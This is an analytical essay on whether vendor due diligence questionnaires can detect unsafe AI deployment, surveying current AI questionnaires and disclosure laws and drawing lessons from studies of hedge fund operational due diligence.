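# Can questionnaire-based due diligence detect unsafe AI deployment?

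## What is questionnaire-based due diligence, and what would count as detection?

Due diligence is the checking that one organisation does on another before trusting it with money, data or customers. Much of it is done in writing. A buyer, investor or insurer sends a firm a due diligence questionnaire, a standard list of questions about the firm's own practices, and bases its decision partly or wholly on the answers. Companies that sell artificial intelligence (AI) now fill in many of these questionnaires.

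For example, a hospital that wants to buy an AI system to recommend medication doses can draw its questions from the *Third-Party AI Risk and Supply Chain Transparency Guide* (2026). The guide comes from the Health Sector Coordinating Council, a US coalition of healthcare providers, insurers and device makers. An appendix lists 25 general questions for any vendor and another 69 for AI vendors, most of them in several parts. The vendor writes the answers. The hospital's procurement, security and clinical staff then read them, score the vendor and recommend approval, conditional approval or rejection.

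In 2023, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, and two other regulators issued guidance for US banks in the same position. They expect a bank to find out whether a vendor can do the job, obey the law and work "in a safe and sound manner". The regulators now want to replace that guidance with a less detailed version. According to Morrison Foerster's *Banking Agencies Issue Proposed Updated Third-Party Risk Management Guidance* (2026), the new version would steer banks and examiners away from "check-the-box exercises". Newsroom America's *Four Federal Regulators Extend Comment Period on Third-Party Risk Management Guidance* (2026) reported that comments are open until December 16. The regulators will rescind the 2023 guidance only once they finish the new version.

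### Practices, statements and checks

Investors use the term operational due diligence for checking how a firm is run, before or during an investment. They examine its controls, people, custody of assets and pricing, but not its investment returns. The aim is to assess operational risk, which is the risk of loss from failed processes, people or systems, including fraud. Brown, Goetzmann and colleagues, in *Mandatory Disclosure and Operational Risk*, give the rogue trading at Barings and the management fraud at Enron as examples. They distinguish these from the collapse of Long-Term Capital Management, a hedge fund that failed because of its credit exposure. In the hospital's purchase, operational due diligence would cover whether anyone at the vendor would notice if the dosing tool started getting doses wrong, but not how often the tool gets a dose right, which is a matter of product performance.

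Self-attestation is a firm's own statement that it follows a practice, with no outside check. The hospital relies on self-attestation if the vendor writes that it tests every new version before release and the hospital files the answer without checking it. Verification means comparing the answer with evidence that the respondent does not control. The hospital could call other customers, as the Health Sector Coordinating Council recommends, or run the new version in its own test environment. The OCC and its fellow regulators point banks to independent tests and to System and Organization Control (SOC) reports, in which an auditor examines a service company's controls. Much evidence falls between self-attestation and verification. For example, a hospital might ask for a summary of the vendor's latest penetration test, a staged attack on the vendor's systems. The testers may well be outsiders,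 but the vendor picks them and provides the summary.

Buyers seldom rely on the questionnaire alone. *AI Vendor Risk*, by the law firm Holland & Hart, lists it alongside audits and certifications, checks of financial stability and inquiries into reputation. A buyer may therefore reject a bad vendor because of a conversation with a former customer, so anyone who wants to know what the questionnaire contributed has to separate its effect from that of the other checks.

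The dosing tool may involve three organisations: an AI company that trained the underlying model, the vendor that built a product on it, and the hospital. The AI company is a developer, meaning an organisation that builds or trains an AI model. The vendor and the hospital are both deployers, meaning organisations that use an AI system in their own work or in a product. The questionnaire goes to the vendor, which may know little about how the AI company works.

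An unsafe deployment practice is a way of releasing, using or overseeing an AI system that leaves a serious and avoidable risk of harm. For example:

- An agent, meaning an AI system that takes actions and does not only produce text, can change medication orders across the whole hospital, and nobody monitors what it does.
- The vendor runs its safety tests on one model, then switches the product to another without repeating them.
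- Nurses who notice a dangerous recommendation have no route for reporting it.
- A software update turns on an AI feature in a device the hospital already owns, and nobody assesses it.

When hospitals take an inventory, they do discover AI features that were added through updates, according to the Health Sector Coordinating Council. A questionnaire at purchase cannot catch these features, because nobody treats an update as a purchase.

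None of these examples depends on how advanced the model is. In a framework for examiners who inspect banks' use of AI, the OCC (2026) suggests classifying risk by the possible consequences, how much agency the bank hands over and how much human oversight remains. On this view, a simple rules-based agent that can initiate transactions could be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps staff with internal drafts. The framework matters more because the model risk guidance that the OCC revised in 2026 excludes generative and agentic AI.

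### From the practice to the decision

A weakness at the vendor changes the hospital's decision only if five things hold:

1. The unsafe practice exists when the vendor answers.
2. Someone in the firm knows of it.
3. The firm states it in the answer.
4. The reader understands what the answer means.
5. The reader acts on it.

An unsafe practice may not exist yet when a vendor answers the questionnaire. A vendor that tests its model in March, answers truthfully in April and swaps in an untested model in June had nothing to disclose in April. Banks face the same problem. The Consumer Bankers Association and three other industry groups (2026) concluded in *Third Party Risk Management* that checks made at a single point in time work less well on their own now that technology changes so fast. They drew on a roundtable of banks, technology companies and current and former regulators. The groups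 want lighter expectations of banks, so their complaints should be treated with some caution, but this one supports continuous monitoring, which is unlikely to reduce banks' work.

Knowledge is unevenly spread within the firm, so the compliance officer who fills in the form may not know that an engineer widened the agent's permissions last month. Some vendors also cannot give a useful answer because they do not understand what the buyer needs to find out. Participants in the roundtable described newer technology firms that were unprepared to respond meaningfully to banks' requests because they were unfamiliar with the rules that bind banks, not because they were resistant.

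Other firms know the answer but leave it out, which they can do without lying. According to the Consumer Bankers Association and its partners, banks often lack the bargaining power to get the information they want from the dominant cloud and AI providers. Campbell (2026) similarly reports, in *Regulators propose new guidance on core providers*, that regulators think core service providers, the companies that run banks' central systems, sometimes give banks little transparency and can disrupt due diligence. A missing answer is still useful if the reader treats it as a gap. Under the 2023 guidance, a bank that cannot get an answer should record the limitation and consider a remedy, such as other evidence, extra controls or a different vendor.

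Detection also depends on who reads the answers. Suppose the hospital asks what monitoring exists for abnormal AI behaviour, which is one of the Health Sector Coordinating Council's questions, and the vendor replies, "We log all outputs and keep them for twelve months." The reply is true but doesn't show that anyone looks at the logs, and a hurried reader will take it to mean that the vendor monitors for abnormal behaviour. The forms also don't always include a method for weighing the replies. Answers to FS-ISAC's *Generative AI Vendor Risk Assessment Guide* (2024), a questionnaire for financial firms, "do not yield a risk rating", so each firm has to apply its own, and two banks could reach opposite conclusions from the same reply.

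Finally, a reader can understand the weakness and buy anyway, perhaps because the clinicians want the tool and the budget expires in December. In finance, Brown and colleagues compared hedge funds whose managers had past legal or regulatory problems with funds whose managers had none. They found no sign that investors gave less new money to the problem funds when performance was good. The investors either lacked the information or thought it immaterial. The study does not show which, so the warning may have been lost when investors decided whether to act on it or well before then.

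Small losses at each step add up. Suppose the unsafe practice exists and each later step succeeds 80% of the time. The reader then understands the weakness in about 51% of cases (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8), and it changes the decision in about 41%. These figures are invented, and they leave out cases where an evasive answer makes the reader suspicious and the reader finds a weakness that the firm never stated.

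### Measuring detection

Four quantities describe how well a check of this kind works. The base rate is the share of all firms examined that have the problem. Sensitivity is the share of firms with the problem that the check flags, and the false positive rate is the share of firms without the problem that it flags. Precision is the share of flagged firms that have the problem, which is what a buyer looking at a worrying form wants to know. It follows from the other three:

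precision = (sensitivity × base rate) / (sensitivity × base rate + false positive rate × (1 − base rate))

The numerator is the share of all firms that are unsafe and flagged. The denominator is the share of all firms that are flagged, including safe firms flagged by mistake.

Suppose hospitals examine 200 vendors, 20 of which have an unsafe deployment practice. The questionnaire has a sensitivity of 60%, so readers flag 12 of the 20. It has a false positive rate of 20%, so they also flag 36 of the 180 safe vendors. Precision is 12 out of 48, or 25%, so three in four flags are false alarms. Of the 152 vendors that pass, 8 are unsafe. Passing therefore lowers the chance that a vendor is unsafe from 10% to a little over 5%, a much smaller reduction than most buyers would assume. If only 2% of vendors were unsafe and the error rates stayed the same, precision would drop to about 6%.

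Whether this result is good enough depends on what the hospitals do with a flag. If they follow up with a telephone call and a request for test records, 36 false alarms are a small burden for finding 12 unsafe vendors, but if they reject every flagged vendor, they turn away 36 sound ones. In either case, they end up using 8 unsafe vendors that passed the questionnaire.

The formula also shows that if readers flag safe and unsafe firms at the same rate, precision equals the base rate and the flag carries no information, however long the form. So a questionnaire detects unsafe deployment only if its readers flag unsafe firms more often than safe ones. To show that it does, someone has to establish which firms were unsafe without relying on the firms' own answers, and the flags have to come before the harm is public. A buyer should also require that the answers add to what it already knew. Brown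 and colleagues found that hedge funds with past problems had borrowed less on average, which they took to suggest that lenders could already tell problem funds from the rest. A truthful disclosure may have been redundant for those lenders.

### Deterrence and liability

A questionnaire that detects nothing can still be worth sending, for instance because it deters unsafe practices. A vendor that expects a question about incident reporting may set up a reporting line before the form arrives, which makes patients safer even if no one reads the answer. Brown and colleagues quote "deterrence of fraud" and "adoption of compliance controls" among the stated purposes of the US rule that made hedge fund managers file disclosures. Deterrence is hard to see in detection data because firms that have improved no longer count as unsafe. However, a vendor may instead improve its answer without changing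 its practice.

Liability questions are about who pays after something goes wrong. The Health Sector Coordinating Council has hospitals ask whether the vendor will cover their losses for harm from AI errors, and who is responsible if the system makes a harmful clinical recommendation. The answers help a lawyer settle terms, but they show very little about whether the system is likely to cause harm, since a vendor with generous insurance and no monitoring could answer both questions well.

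Banks have another reason to collect an answer to every question, whether or not anyone expects to learn from it. Morrison Foerster points out that banks would remain liable under the proposed guidance for what their vendors do in regulated activities, and participants in the bankers' roundtable thought that examiners tended to treat the existing guidance as a static checklist. The widespread use of questionnaires is therefore poor evidence that they detect anything.

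### Why compare AI with asset management?

Few studies have tested whether written answers reveal real weaknesses in AI, but asset management, the business of investing other people's money, has decades of data on a similar exercise. Hedge funds often rely on secret models and positions, so outsiders depend heavily on what the managers report about themselves. Some of those reports are public, notably Form ADV, a disclosure that investment advisers must file with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Outcomes are also on record. The commercial database that Brown and colleagues used listed 2,491 defunct funds and 4,019 live ones. Researchers can therefore check whether the paperwork pointed to the firms that later failed or committed fraud. Brown has argued that measures of operational risk do indicate fund failure in the longer term, and a study of investigators' reports on hedge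 funds tested the idea directly.

Investment funds are a far from perfect match for AI vendors. Much of Form ADV covers fairly fixed facts, such as past convictions and ownership, whereas an AI vendor describes working practices that may change with the next update. A fund's collapse leaves a dated record, but a wrong dose caused by an AI system may be recorded as a clinician's mistake or never be discovered. Fraud is deliberate, so at least one person at a fraudulent fund knows the true answer, while an AI vendor can be unsafe without anyone there knowing.

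## What do AI questionnaires ask, and who checks the answers?

The vendor of the hospital's dosing tool will probably have to fill in several questionnaires, because different kinds of buyer use different forms. The developer of the underlying model can also report voluntarily under a scheme of the G7 group of large economies. The European Union and California already require the largest developers to document or publish how they handle risk, and New York will from January 2027.

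### The forms that buyers use

The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, maintains the AI Controls Matrix, a list of measures that firms can take to secure and govern AI. Version 1.1 has 247 control objectives in 18 domains, according to Virtualization Review's *Cloud Security AI Controls Matrix Turns AI Governance Into Assessment Framework* (2026). The alliance's *AI Consensus Assessments Initiative Questionnaire (AI-CAIQ) v1.1* (2026) turns the controls into questions for vendors and has a section for vendors to justify their answers and provide evidence.

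A vendor can publish its completed AI-CAIQ in a public registry through the STAR for AI programme. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Demonstrate Trusted AI Security with STAR for AI* sets out two levels. At Level 1 the vendor assesses itself, with no third-party audit. At Level 2 an independent assessor examines the vendor, for example by extending a certification against ISO/IEC 27001 (information security) or ISO/IEC 42001 (AI management). The alliance calls both levels "certification", so a buyer who sees the STAR name needs to check which level it refers to. Level 2 is verification if the auditor does the job properly, but some audit certificates in the security industry have turned out to be false.

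Level 1 vendors can also earn a badge, Valid-AI-ted, if an AI system gives their answers a passing score. The Cloud Security Alliance first built the scoring for its older cloud questionnaire, where it acknowledges that self-assessments vary widely in quality and leave customers to interpret them. The alliance says a pass gives assurance that the vendor did the assessment with care and reached "a robust security baseline". It is plausible that a pass indicates care, since careless answers tend to be recognizable, but the claim about the baseline goes too far if the software's only evidence is the vendor's own account.

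The resubmission rules make this worse. According to the Cloud Security Alliance's *Valid-AI-ted*, members could submit as often as they liked at launch, and non-members could resubmit 10 times. A vendor that fails might raise its score by adding the missing control or by rewriting the paragraph about it. The alliance wants to eventually use configuration data and audit logs, which would be much closer to verification.

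Many large companies use the Standardized Information Gathering questionnaire, or SIG, from Shared Assessments, a membership organisation for managing third-party risk. Shared Assessments' *2026 SIG Workbook Updates* puts the number of users in the thousands. The 2026 edition has no new risk domain for AI but makes AI governance a standard requirement, according to *SIG 2026* by Mitratech, which sells software that includes the questionnaire. Shared Assessments' *SIG EV Questionnaire* lists the standards that the questions map to, including ISO/IEC 42001 and the AI risk framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The mapping saves a vendor some work if it already follows one of these standards, but it isn't evidence that the vendor does, and it is up to the buyer to check.

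Universities use the Higher Education Community Vendor Assessment Toolkit (HECVAT), which volunteers maintain with EDUCAUSE, an association for technology in higher education. The University of Massachusetts system requires it from every supplier of AI products. SaltyCloud's *HECVAT 4.0* (2025) counts 32 questions about AI among the 321 in the current version. They include whether the vendor can switch off AI features quickly and whether it uses customers' inputs to tune its models. Another, paraphrased in HECVAT Pro's *AI Model Data Deletion Capabilities*, is whether the vendor can remove a customer's sensitive data from a model. Vendors have to give more than a yes or no, since either answer leads to further questions.

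However, the AI section opens only if the vendor says its product uses AI or will within 12 months. A vendor that wrongly answers no never sees the 32 questions. The American Civil Liberties Union sends its *Generative AI Vendor Questionnaire* (2025) to its own suppliers, who complete it only if nobody can turn off the generative AI in their product. If the AI can be turned off but stays on in practice, the product goes through only the ordinary security and privacy reviews.

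Nobody checks HECVAT answers centrally. EDUCAUSE's *HECVAT FAQs for Corporations* states that the association does not collect completed forms, and that a public index of them closed in July 2025, by which time many had become outdated. Each university judges the answers against its own policies and tolerance for risk. Reviewers who want a "lite" evaluation can review only the questions marked with an asterisk, according to EDUCAUSE's *HECVAT FAQs for Higher Education*. Most universities also accept a SOC 2 Type 2 report, which covers how controls worked over a period of time, but it helps with AI only if the auditor looked at the AI controls. SaltyCloud, which sells software for managing third-party risk and so has an interest in a high number, reports that 63% of institutions have no formal process for it. Even if the true share were half that, many forms would go to readers with no set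 method for judging them.

A vendor's liability for a false answer depends mostly on the contract. If the hospital writes the answers into the contract as promises, it can sue for breach when one is false. If it only files them, it would usually have to show that it relied on a misrepresentation, which is harder and more expensive.

### Reports to governments and the public

The G7 began the Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) in 2023 and later asked the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) to find ways of monitoring the resulting code of conduct for AI companies. The OECD created the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework, under which developers and deployers answer a standard set of questions and the OECD publishes their answers. The first round, in 2025, produced 25 reports. ABEJA, a Japanese AI company, filed 10 pages, Hitachi 18 and Amazon 23, according to *The HAIP Reporting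 Framework* (Bogen, Kerry and colleagues, 2026).

The OECD (2026) launched version 2.0 of its questionnaire on May 28, 2026. More than 50 organisations had pledged to use it, including Amazon, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. In guidance for the version 2.0 pilot, the OECD estimated that the form takes about 3 to 4 hours to complete. At a company the size of Amazon, that leaves the people filling it in little time to find out anything they don't already know.

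Each organisation attests that its answers are true to the best of its knowledge. OECD staff then check that the organisation is based in an eligible jurisdiction, has answered every question and has provided working links. According to the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, the staff "will not assess or verify the substance of submissions". They can request supporting information, which stays private. The OECD may remove an organisation from the list of participants if it knowingly gave inaccurate information or acts out of line with what it reported.

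Someone else would therefore have to discover the falsehood. Publication makes this more likely, because an engineer or a former customer can compare the company's claims with what they saw. This also applies to the answers some developers give to the Future of Life Institute's published survey. But a HECVAT form that passes privately between a vendor and a university may never reach anyone who could recognize a false answer.

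The EU penalizes false information much more heavily. Since August 2025, its AI Act has required developers of general-purpose AI models to document them, and a voluntary Code of Practice gives them a standard way to comply. Developers that sign the Code's transparency chapter complete a Model Documentation Form, which includes details of training data, computing power and energy use. They give some of this information to companies that build on the model, such as the dosing vendor, and other parts to the EU's AI Office on request. Under the Code's safety chapter, developers of the most capable models also send the office a report on each model with the results of safety evaluations. The Code generally expects outside evaluators to take part, with some exceptions. The public sees at most summaries of the information developers provide.

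Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine these developers up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. One of the grounds is supplying incorrect or misleading information in reply to a formal request. The Commission can also evaluate a model itself, so it doesn't have to rely only on the developer's account.

California's SB 53, in force since January 1, 2026, relies more on public disclosure. Developers that have annual revenue above $500 million and train models with very large amounts of computing power must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk. When they release a new model, they must also publish summaries of their risk assessments, the results and the extent of outsiders' involvement. They may redact trade secrets and security details. The law prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk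 or about following the framework, unless the statements were made in good faith and were reasonable at the time. It does not require an outside audit, but the state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation.

New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, takes effect on January 1, 2027. After amendments it resembles California's law, but it requires developers to report safety incidents within 72 hours and sets up an oversight office in the state's Department of Financial Services. Penalties go up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

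A fine of $1 million is at most 0.2% of the revenue of any company that SB 53 classes as large, so it will deter lying mainly through the embarrassment of being caught. The law is also narrow, because it counts a risk as catastrophic only if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. A dosing tool that harms patients one at a time would normally fall outside its scope.

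| Instrument | Who asks | Who answers | Public? | Who verifies | Cost of a false answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI-CAIQ, STAR for AI Level 1 | Cloud Security Alliance, for buyers | Vendor | Yes, in a registry | Nobody; automated scoring is optional | No fixed fine; possible legal claims by buyers |
| STAR for AI Level 2 | Cloud Security Alliance, for buyers | Vendor | The listing is | Independent assessor | Possible loss of certification; legal claims |
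| SIG | Buyer | Vendor | Not as a rule | Buyer, if it chooses | Depends on the contract |
| HECVAT | University | Vendor | Not centrally | University, if it chooses | Depends on the contract |
| Hiroshima framework | OECD, for the G7 | Developers and deployers | Yes | Nobody; OECD checks completeness | Removal from the list |
| EU Code of Practice | AI Office and companies that build on the model | Developers of general-purpose models that sign | Summaries at most | AI Office can; outside evaluators for the most capable models | Up to 3% of turnover or €15 million under the AI Act |
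| SB 53 | California | Mainly large frontier developers | Yes, with redactions | No required audit; attorney general enforces | Up to $1 million per violation |
| RAISE Act (from January 2027) | New York | Large frontier developers | Yes, with redactions | No required audit; state office oversees | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million |

### Policies, operation and results

A question may be about whether a policy exists, whether a control operates, or what result the control produced. At the dosing vendor, a written policy might require staff to monitor the tool for abnormal recommendations. The control operates if someone reads the alerts. The result is how many dangerous doses the monitoring caught and how many it missed.

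The Cloud Security Alliance gives "Are audit policies reviewed annually?" as a sample question from the AI-CAIQ. A vendor could truthfully say yes if a committee rereads the policy every year, even if nobody has ever carried out an audit. The control behind the question, as set out in the Alliance's *AICM v1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)*, also requires the developer to apply and evaluate its audit policies, so a Level 2 assessor should check more than the date of the last review.

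The Hiroshima form has a question about operation: "Are steps taken to address reported incidents documented and maintained internally?" A buyer could easily verify the answer by asking to see the records for the last three incidents. GovRAMP, which runs a cloud security programme for US state and local governments, suggests that agencies ask vendors which protections apply to the agency's data, and then "how can we independently validate that they are enforced?" If a vendor has no answer, the agency at least learns that it will have to take the vendor's word.

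Purdue University's *AI Use Case Vendor Questionnaire* (2026) asks, "What foreseeable risks or harms could arise from using this service?" On its own, the question calls for a prediction, but the instructions tell respondents to include results from impact assessments. In Purdue's weak sample answer, the risk is minimal "because staff are required to check the output", which the university considers too generic to evaluate. The strong sample answer describes a particular failure, in which the AI invents details of a policy while drafting an email. Purdue calls this answer "specific and verifiable", but someone at the university would still have to check the draft emails to verify it.

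The full text of the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Process Voluntary Reporting Framework V2.0* is public, so it is possible to estimate how often each kind of question appears. The count below classifies each of the 31 numbered questions once, by its main wording. It classifies Question 14 by its follow-up about controls on AI agents instead, because the main question only establishes whether the organisation develops or deploys them. The policy category includes definitions, standards, governance roles, reporting channels and reward programmes, since an organisation can have all of these without using them much.

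| What the question is about | Questions | Share | Question numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether a policy or arrangement exists | 7 | 23% | 1, 3, 4, 5, 17, 21, 25 |
| Whether or how a control operates | 13 | 42% | 2, 7–14, 22, 23, 26, 27 |
| What result a control produced | 0 | 0% | None |
| Other activities, such as publishing, research and public education | 11 | 35% | 6, 15, 16, 18–20, 24, 28–31 |

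Some of these choices are debatable. A reporting channel, a reward programme or the use of a technical standard could count as operation, and moving those four questions (3, 4, 5 and 25) would leave 3 on policy and 17 on operation. The count of zero for questions that require a measured safety result is more certain, because no follow-up requires one either. Many questions have a "Tools used / Metrics used" field, but it is for the name of a metric, not its value. Question 15.A comes closest to requiring a result. It is about whether the organisation's public documents summarise results from safety evaluations and red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses. The organisation then provides links, which may lead to real results, but the OECD checks only that the links are accessible.

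The 42% also overstates how much the form reveals about operation, because a question about operation doesn't necessarily produce evidence of it. Question 13, on monitoring after deployment, includes a box marked "Conduct post-deployment monitoring". A vendor that logs every output but never reads the logs could honestly tick it. Organisations answered version 1 in free text, as a sample form from the OECD (2025) shows. Version 2.0 keeps some text fields but adds long lists of boxes. These make companies easier to compare, but they also remind each company of practices it might not have thought to mention. However, the follow-up about AI agents includes the option "Not currently implemented", which makes it easier to admit a gap.

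SB 53 requires developers to summarize the results of catastrophic risk assessments, and the EU's Code requires them to provide evaluation results for the most capable models. The dosing vendor has neither duty, so the hospital would have to request results itself, for instance the number of dangerous recommendations that customers reported last year, and compare them with its own incident log. It would also need to know how the vendor collects reports. If nurses have no way to report a dangerous dose, the vendor can truthfully answer that none were reported.

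## Did due diligence reports on hedge funds predict which funds would fail?

Hedge fund investors can hire a firm to question a fund's manager and check the answers with outsiders. This means they sometimes learn which answers were false, which a hospital that files a vendor's answers rarely does. *Trust and Delegation* (Brown, Goetzmann and colleagues, 2009) analysed 444 of these investigations and tracked what happened to the funds. Funds with weak controls and untruthful managers were more likely to disappear afterwards, but the link is weaker than the paper's abstract suggests. Some of the most useful information came from the outside checks.

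Most of the numbers below come from the November 2009 working paper. The first draft, from June 2009, includes tests of individual items, which the authors later replaced with a single score. *Trust and delegation* (Brown, Goetzmann and colleagues, 2012), the journal version, has the same main conclusion, that operational risk makes poor performance and "fund disappearance" more likely.

### How the investigators worked

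The reports came from HedgeFundDueDiligence.com, which investigated funds run by 403 advisers between 2003 and 2008. Its clients were mainly funds of hedge funds, which invest in hedge funds. A report usually ran 100 to 200 pages and took four to eight weeks to complete. By 2009, a report cost $12,500.

The investigators first gathered the manager's own account by reading the fund's marketing material, interviewing the manager on site and having the manager fill in forms. The manager signed a form with several yes/no questions about past legal and regulatory trouble. This part of the investigation closely resembles an AI vendor questionnaire.

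They then asked the fund's administrator, usually an outside company that keeps the books, to confirm the fund's controls, assets and returns. They ran background checks on the management company and its key staff, and tried to confirm with the auditor that the audit was genuine. Most auditors answered only the simplest questions, and some would not say whether the fund was a client, even with the fund's permission. A hospital that calls an AI vendor's outside tester might get the same response.

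### How honest were the managers?

Of the funds investigated, 41% had a past lawsuit or regulatory problem. Brown and colleagues sorted them by how much the manager had admitted before the background check:

| What the manager disclosed | Authors' label | Share of all funds |
|---|---|---|
| All past problems | Truth-teller | 23% |
| Some problems, but not others | Strategic misstatement | 6% |
| No problems, although the fund had some | Misstatement | 9% |
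| No problems, and the check found none | No label | 59% |

The remaining 2% had past problems but fit none of the three labels. The June draft called the middle two groups "strategic liars" and "liars". The later terms are fairer, because a manager may forget a lawsuit or not realise that it counts. Even so, 15% of the funds gave a false account of their record to a company they knew would check it. The share rises to 21% if it includes managers who misdescribed their own backgrounds.

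The third row matters most for anyone who relies on questionnaires. Brown and colleagues put the share at about 10% in their discussion. These funds would have looked clean based on what they volunteered and any due diligence questionnaires they had already prepared, and only the background checks showed that they weren't.

These shares let us estimate how well the signed form worked by itself. About 183 funds had a past problem, and about 142 of them admitted to at least one, so the form's sensitivity was roughly 78%. Its false positive rate was presumably close to zero, since few managers would report a lawsuit that never happened. Of the roughly 301 funds that reported no problems, 41 had one. A clean form therefore lowered the chance of a past problem from 41% to about 14%.

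However, the managers had unusually strong reasons to answer carefully. The questions had yes or no answers, much of the truth was on public record, and the managers knew that someone would check it. An AI vendor that answers a question about monitoring for abnormal behaviour has none of these reasons. The estimate also makes the form look better than it was, because it counts only the problems that the investigators found.

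Managers were wrong about their present operations too. In 16% of cases, the manager and the administrator gave different accounts of who had to sign before money could leave the fund. In 21%, the manager said something in an interview that the documents contradicted, and one manager overstated the fund's assets by more than $300 million. The investigators found a conflict over the assets at 10% of funds and could not verify them at another 8%. They found a conflict over returns at about 5% and could not verify returns at about 9%. At 14% of funds, the manager or the administrator refused to answer a question. Altogether, 42% of the funds had a misrepresentation or another verification problem.

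Dishonesty probably explains only part of this. Funds with a clean legal record disagreed with their administrators about payment controls about as often (17%) as funds with past problems (15%). Their managers also made nearly as many mistakes in interviews. Some managers may not have known how their own firms moved money. A compliance officer at an AI vendor may know just as little about the engineers' work, and signing the form would not correct that.

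The full title of NYU Stern's press release *New Research Reveals that One in Five Hedge Funds Misrepresent Funds* (2009) wrongly extends the one-in-five figure to performance. The 21% refers to misstatements about legal history and personal background. It also isn't a rate for hedge funds in general, since investors had picked these funds for investigation.

### How the authors turned a report into a score

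Brown and colleagues extracted 45 variables from each report. They built a single score for operational risk, the ω-score (omega score), using canonical correlation, a method for finding what two lists of facts have in common.

One list contained traits that earlier research had linked to fund failure, such as past returns, size, age, fees, borrowing and how long investors must leave their money in. These traits came from TASS and CISDM, two commercial databases to which hedge funds report voluntarily. The other list came from the investigators' reports and covered the auditor, the pricing of the portfolio, the accounting, the payment controls and whether the manager had made a misstatement.

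The method gives every item on both lists a weight and adds up the weighted items, so that each fund has one total per list. It then chooses the weights that make the two totals correlate as strongly as possible. If x₁, x₂ and so on are the database traits and y₁, y₂ and so on are the items from the report, it looks for weights a and b that maximise

correlation(a₁x₁ + a₂x₂ + …, b₁y₁ + b₂y₂ + …)

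The highest achievable correlation was 0.48. The ω-score is the second total, b₁y₁ + b₂y₂ + …, so it uses only items from the investigation. A high score means high operational risk.

The loadings show how each item relates to the score. An item with a negative loading goes with lower risk.

| Item in the report | Loading |
|---|---|
| One of the four largest accounting firms audits the fund | −0.90 |
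| The fund does its daily accounting in-house | 0.42 |
| Misstatement at a fund with in-house accounting | 0.40 |
| Outsiders price the whole portfolio | −0.39 |
| Misstatement | 0.23 |
| Misstatement at a fund with strong payment controls | 0.19 |
| Strong payment controls | 0.09 (not significant) |

Two further combinations had loadings near zero. The auditor clearly matters most. Brown and colleagues suggest that this is partly because big accounting firms investigate potential clients and turn away the risky ones, so a famous auditor's name is evidence that someone else has already done some due diligence. Pricing matters because hedge funds often hold assets that rarely trade, so somebody has to estimate their value. A manager who does this alone can make the fund's returns look better than they are.

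The authors did not use the later failures to set the weights, so they could not have tailored the score to them. But canonical correlation gives the most weight to the findings that best match what the databases already contain, which is a serious drawback for a buyer. It will give little weight to an alarming discovery that has no connection with a fund's size, age or fees, although that is the kind of discovery that would justify paying $12,500.

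### Correcting for who was investigated

Brown and colleagues compared the investigated funds with thousands of others in the databases and found that investors tended to commission reports on large funds with high, steady past returns and high fees. Funds with a major auditor were less likely to be investigated, perhaps because investors trusted the auditor's name. Returns typically peaked about three months before the report, so many of these funds were probably going to do worse afterwards whatever the investigators found.

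To correct for this, the study used a method devised by the economist James Heckman. It first estimated each fund's chance of being investigated from the fund's visible traits, then used that estimate to calculate a quantity called the inverse Mills ratio. The ratio is high for a fund that was investigated even though its traits made an investigation unlikely. An investor may have had a private reason to look at such a fund, such as a rumour. Before building the score, the study removed any variation in the report items that was associated with this ratio. It also included the ratio in the model of failure, so that the effects of hidden reasons for an investigation would not be mistaken for effects of operational risk.

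The ratio made no significant difference in the failure model, which is mildly reassuring. However, the correction is most reliable when some trait affects which funds get investigated but not which ones fail. Size, past returns and fees are poor candidates because they are in the score precisely because earlier studies had linked them to failure. The journal version uses an extended form of the correction, but we can learn little from any version about funds that nobody wanted to buy.

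### Did the score predict failure?

The authors tested the score with a Cox proportional hazards model, which medical researchers often use to study how long patients survive. The hazard is the risk that a fund dies at a given moment, provided it has survived until then. The model multiplies a baseline hazard, shared by all funds, by a factor that depends on each fund's characteristics:

hazard = baseline hazard × exp(β₁ × ω + β₂ × volatility + β₃ × ω × volatility + …)

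Volatility here means how much a fund's monthly returns vary. The model can include funds that were still operating when the data ended, because it uses how long they had survived by then.

The estimate for β₁ was 0.325, so each extra point on the ω-score was associated with a 38% higher hazard (exp(0.325) ≈ 1.38), before accounting for volatility. The result is only just significant, with a t-statistic of 2.01 against the usual threshold of about 1.96. For comparison, the financial crisis roughly doubled the hazard for every fund.

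An increase of 38% is modest for a buyer. If, hypothetically, 10% of funds with an average score died within a year, about 13.5% of funds scoring one point higher would die, and the other 86.5% would survive. A fund's ω-score alone is therefore not enough reason to reject it. The study has no cutoff above which a fund counts as flagged, so there is no sensitivity or precision to compare with those of other checks.

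Volatility makes the finding harder to interpret. The estimate for β₃ is −17.2 and significant, so the score predicted failure best among funds with steady reported returns. Brown and colleagues think some of these funds were smoothing their returns, reporting steadier results than they really had. This is plausible, and would make steady returns at a badly controlled fund a warning sign.

But how far the 38% applies depends on how the authors measured volatility, which the paper leaves unclear. It describes the variable as a logarithm, which would imply absurdly large effects. If the authors entered monthly volatility as a plain decimal, the score's effect would disappear at a volatility of about 1.9%. The median among investigated funds in the databases was 2.05%, according to the June draft, so a higher score would have predicted no extra risk for more than half of them. If the authors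 measured volatility relative to the average, the 38% would apply to an average fund. The score's value for ordinary funds is therefore much less certain than the abstract implies when it states that the score "significantly predicts subsequent fund failure".

The score predicted performance better than it predicted failure. Funds with high scores later reported lower risk-adjusted returns, and this result was far more statistically significant, with a t-statistic of about −7. Investors nonetheless gave high-scoring funds no less money. The funds reported these returns themselves, which is a weakness in a study of managers who misreport. In the June draft, funds whose managers had disclosed some problems and hidden others later reported better performance than the rest. The authors suspected that these managers might also have reported their returns selectively.

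### Which findings carried the signal?

The loadings do not show which items predict failure, because they reflect how well each item matches the database traits. The June draft is more helpful because Brown and colleagues put the items into the survival model separately, alongside each fund's size, age, fees and past returns. This tested whether each item helped predict failure beyond what an investor could already look up.

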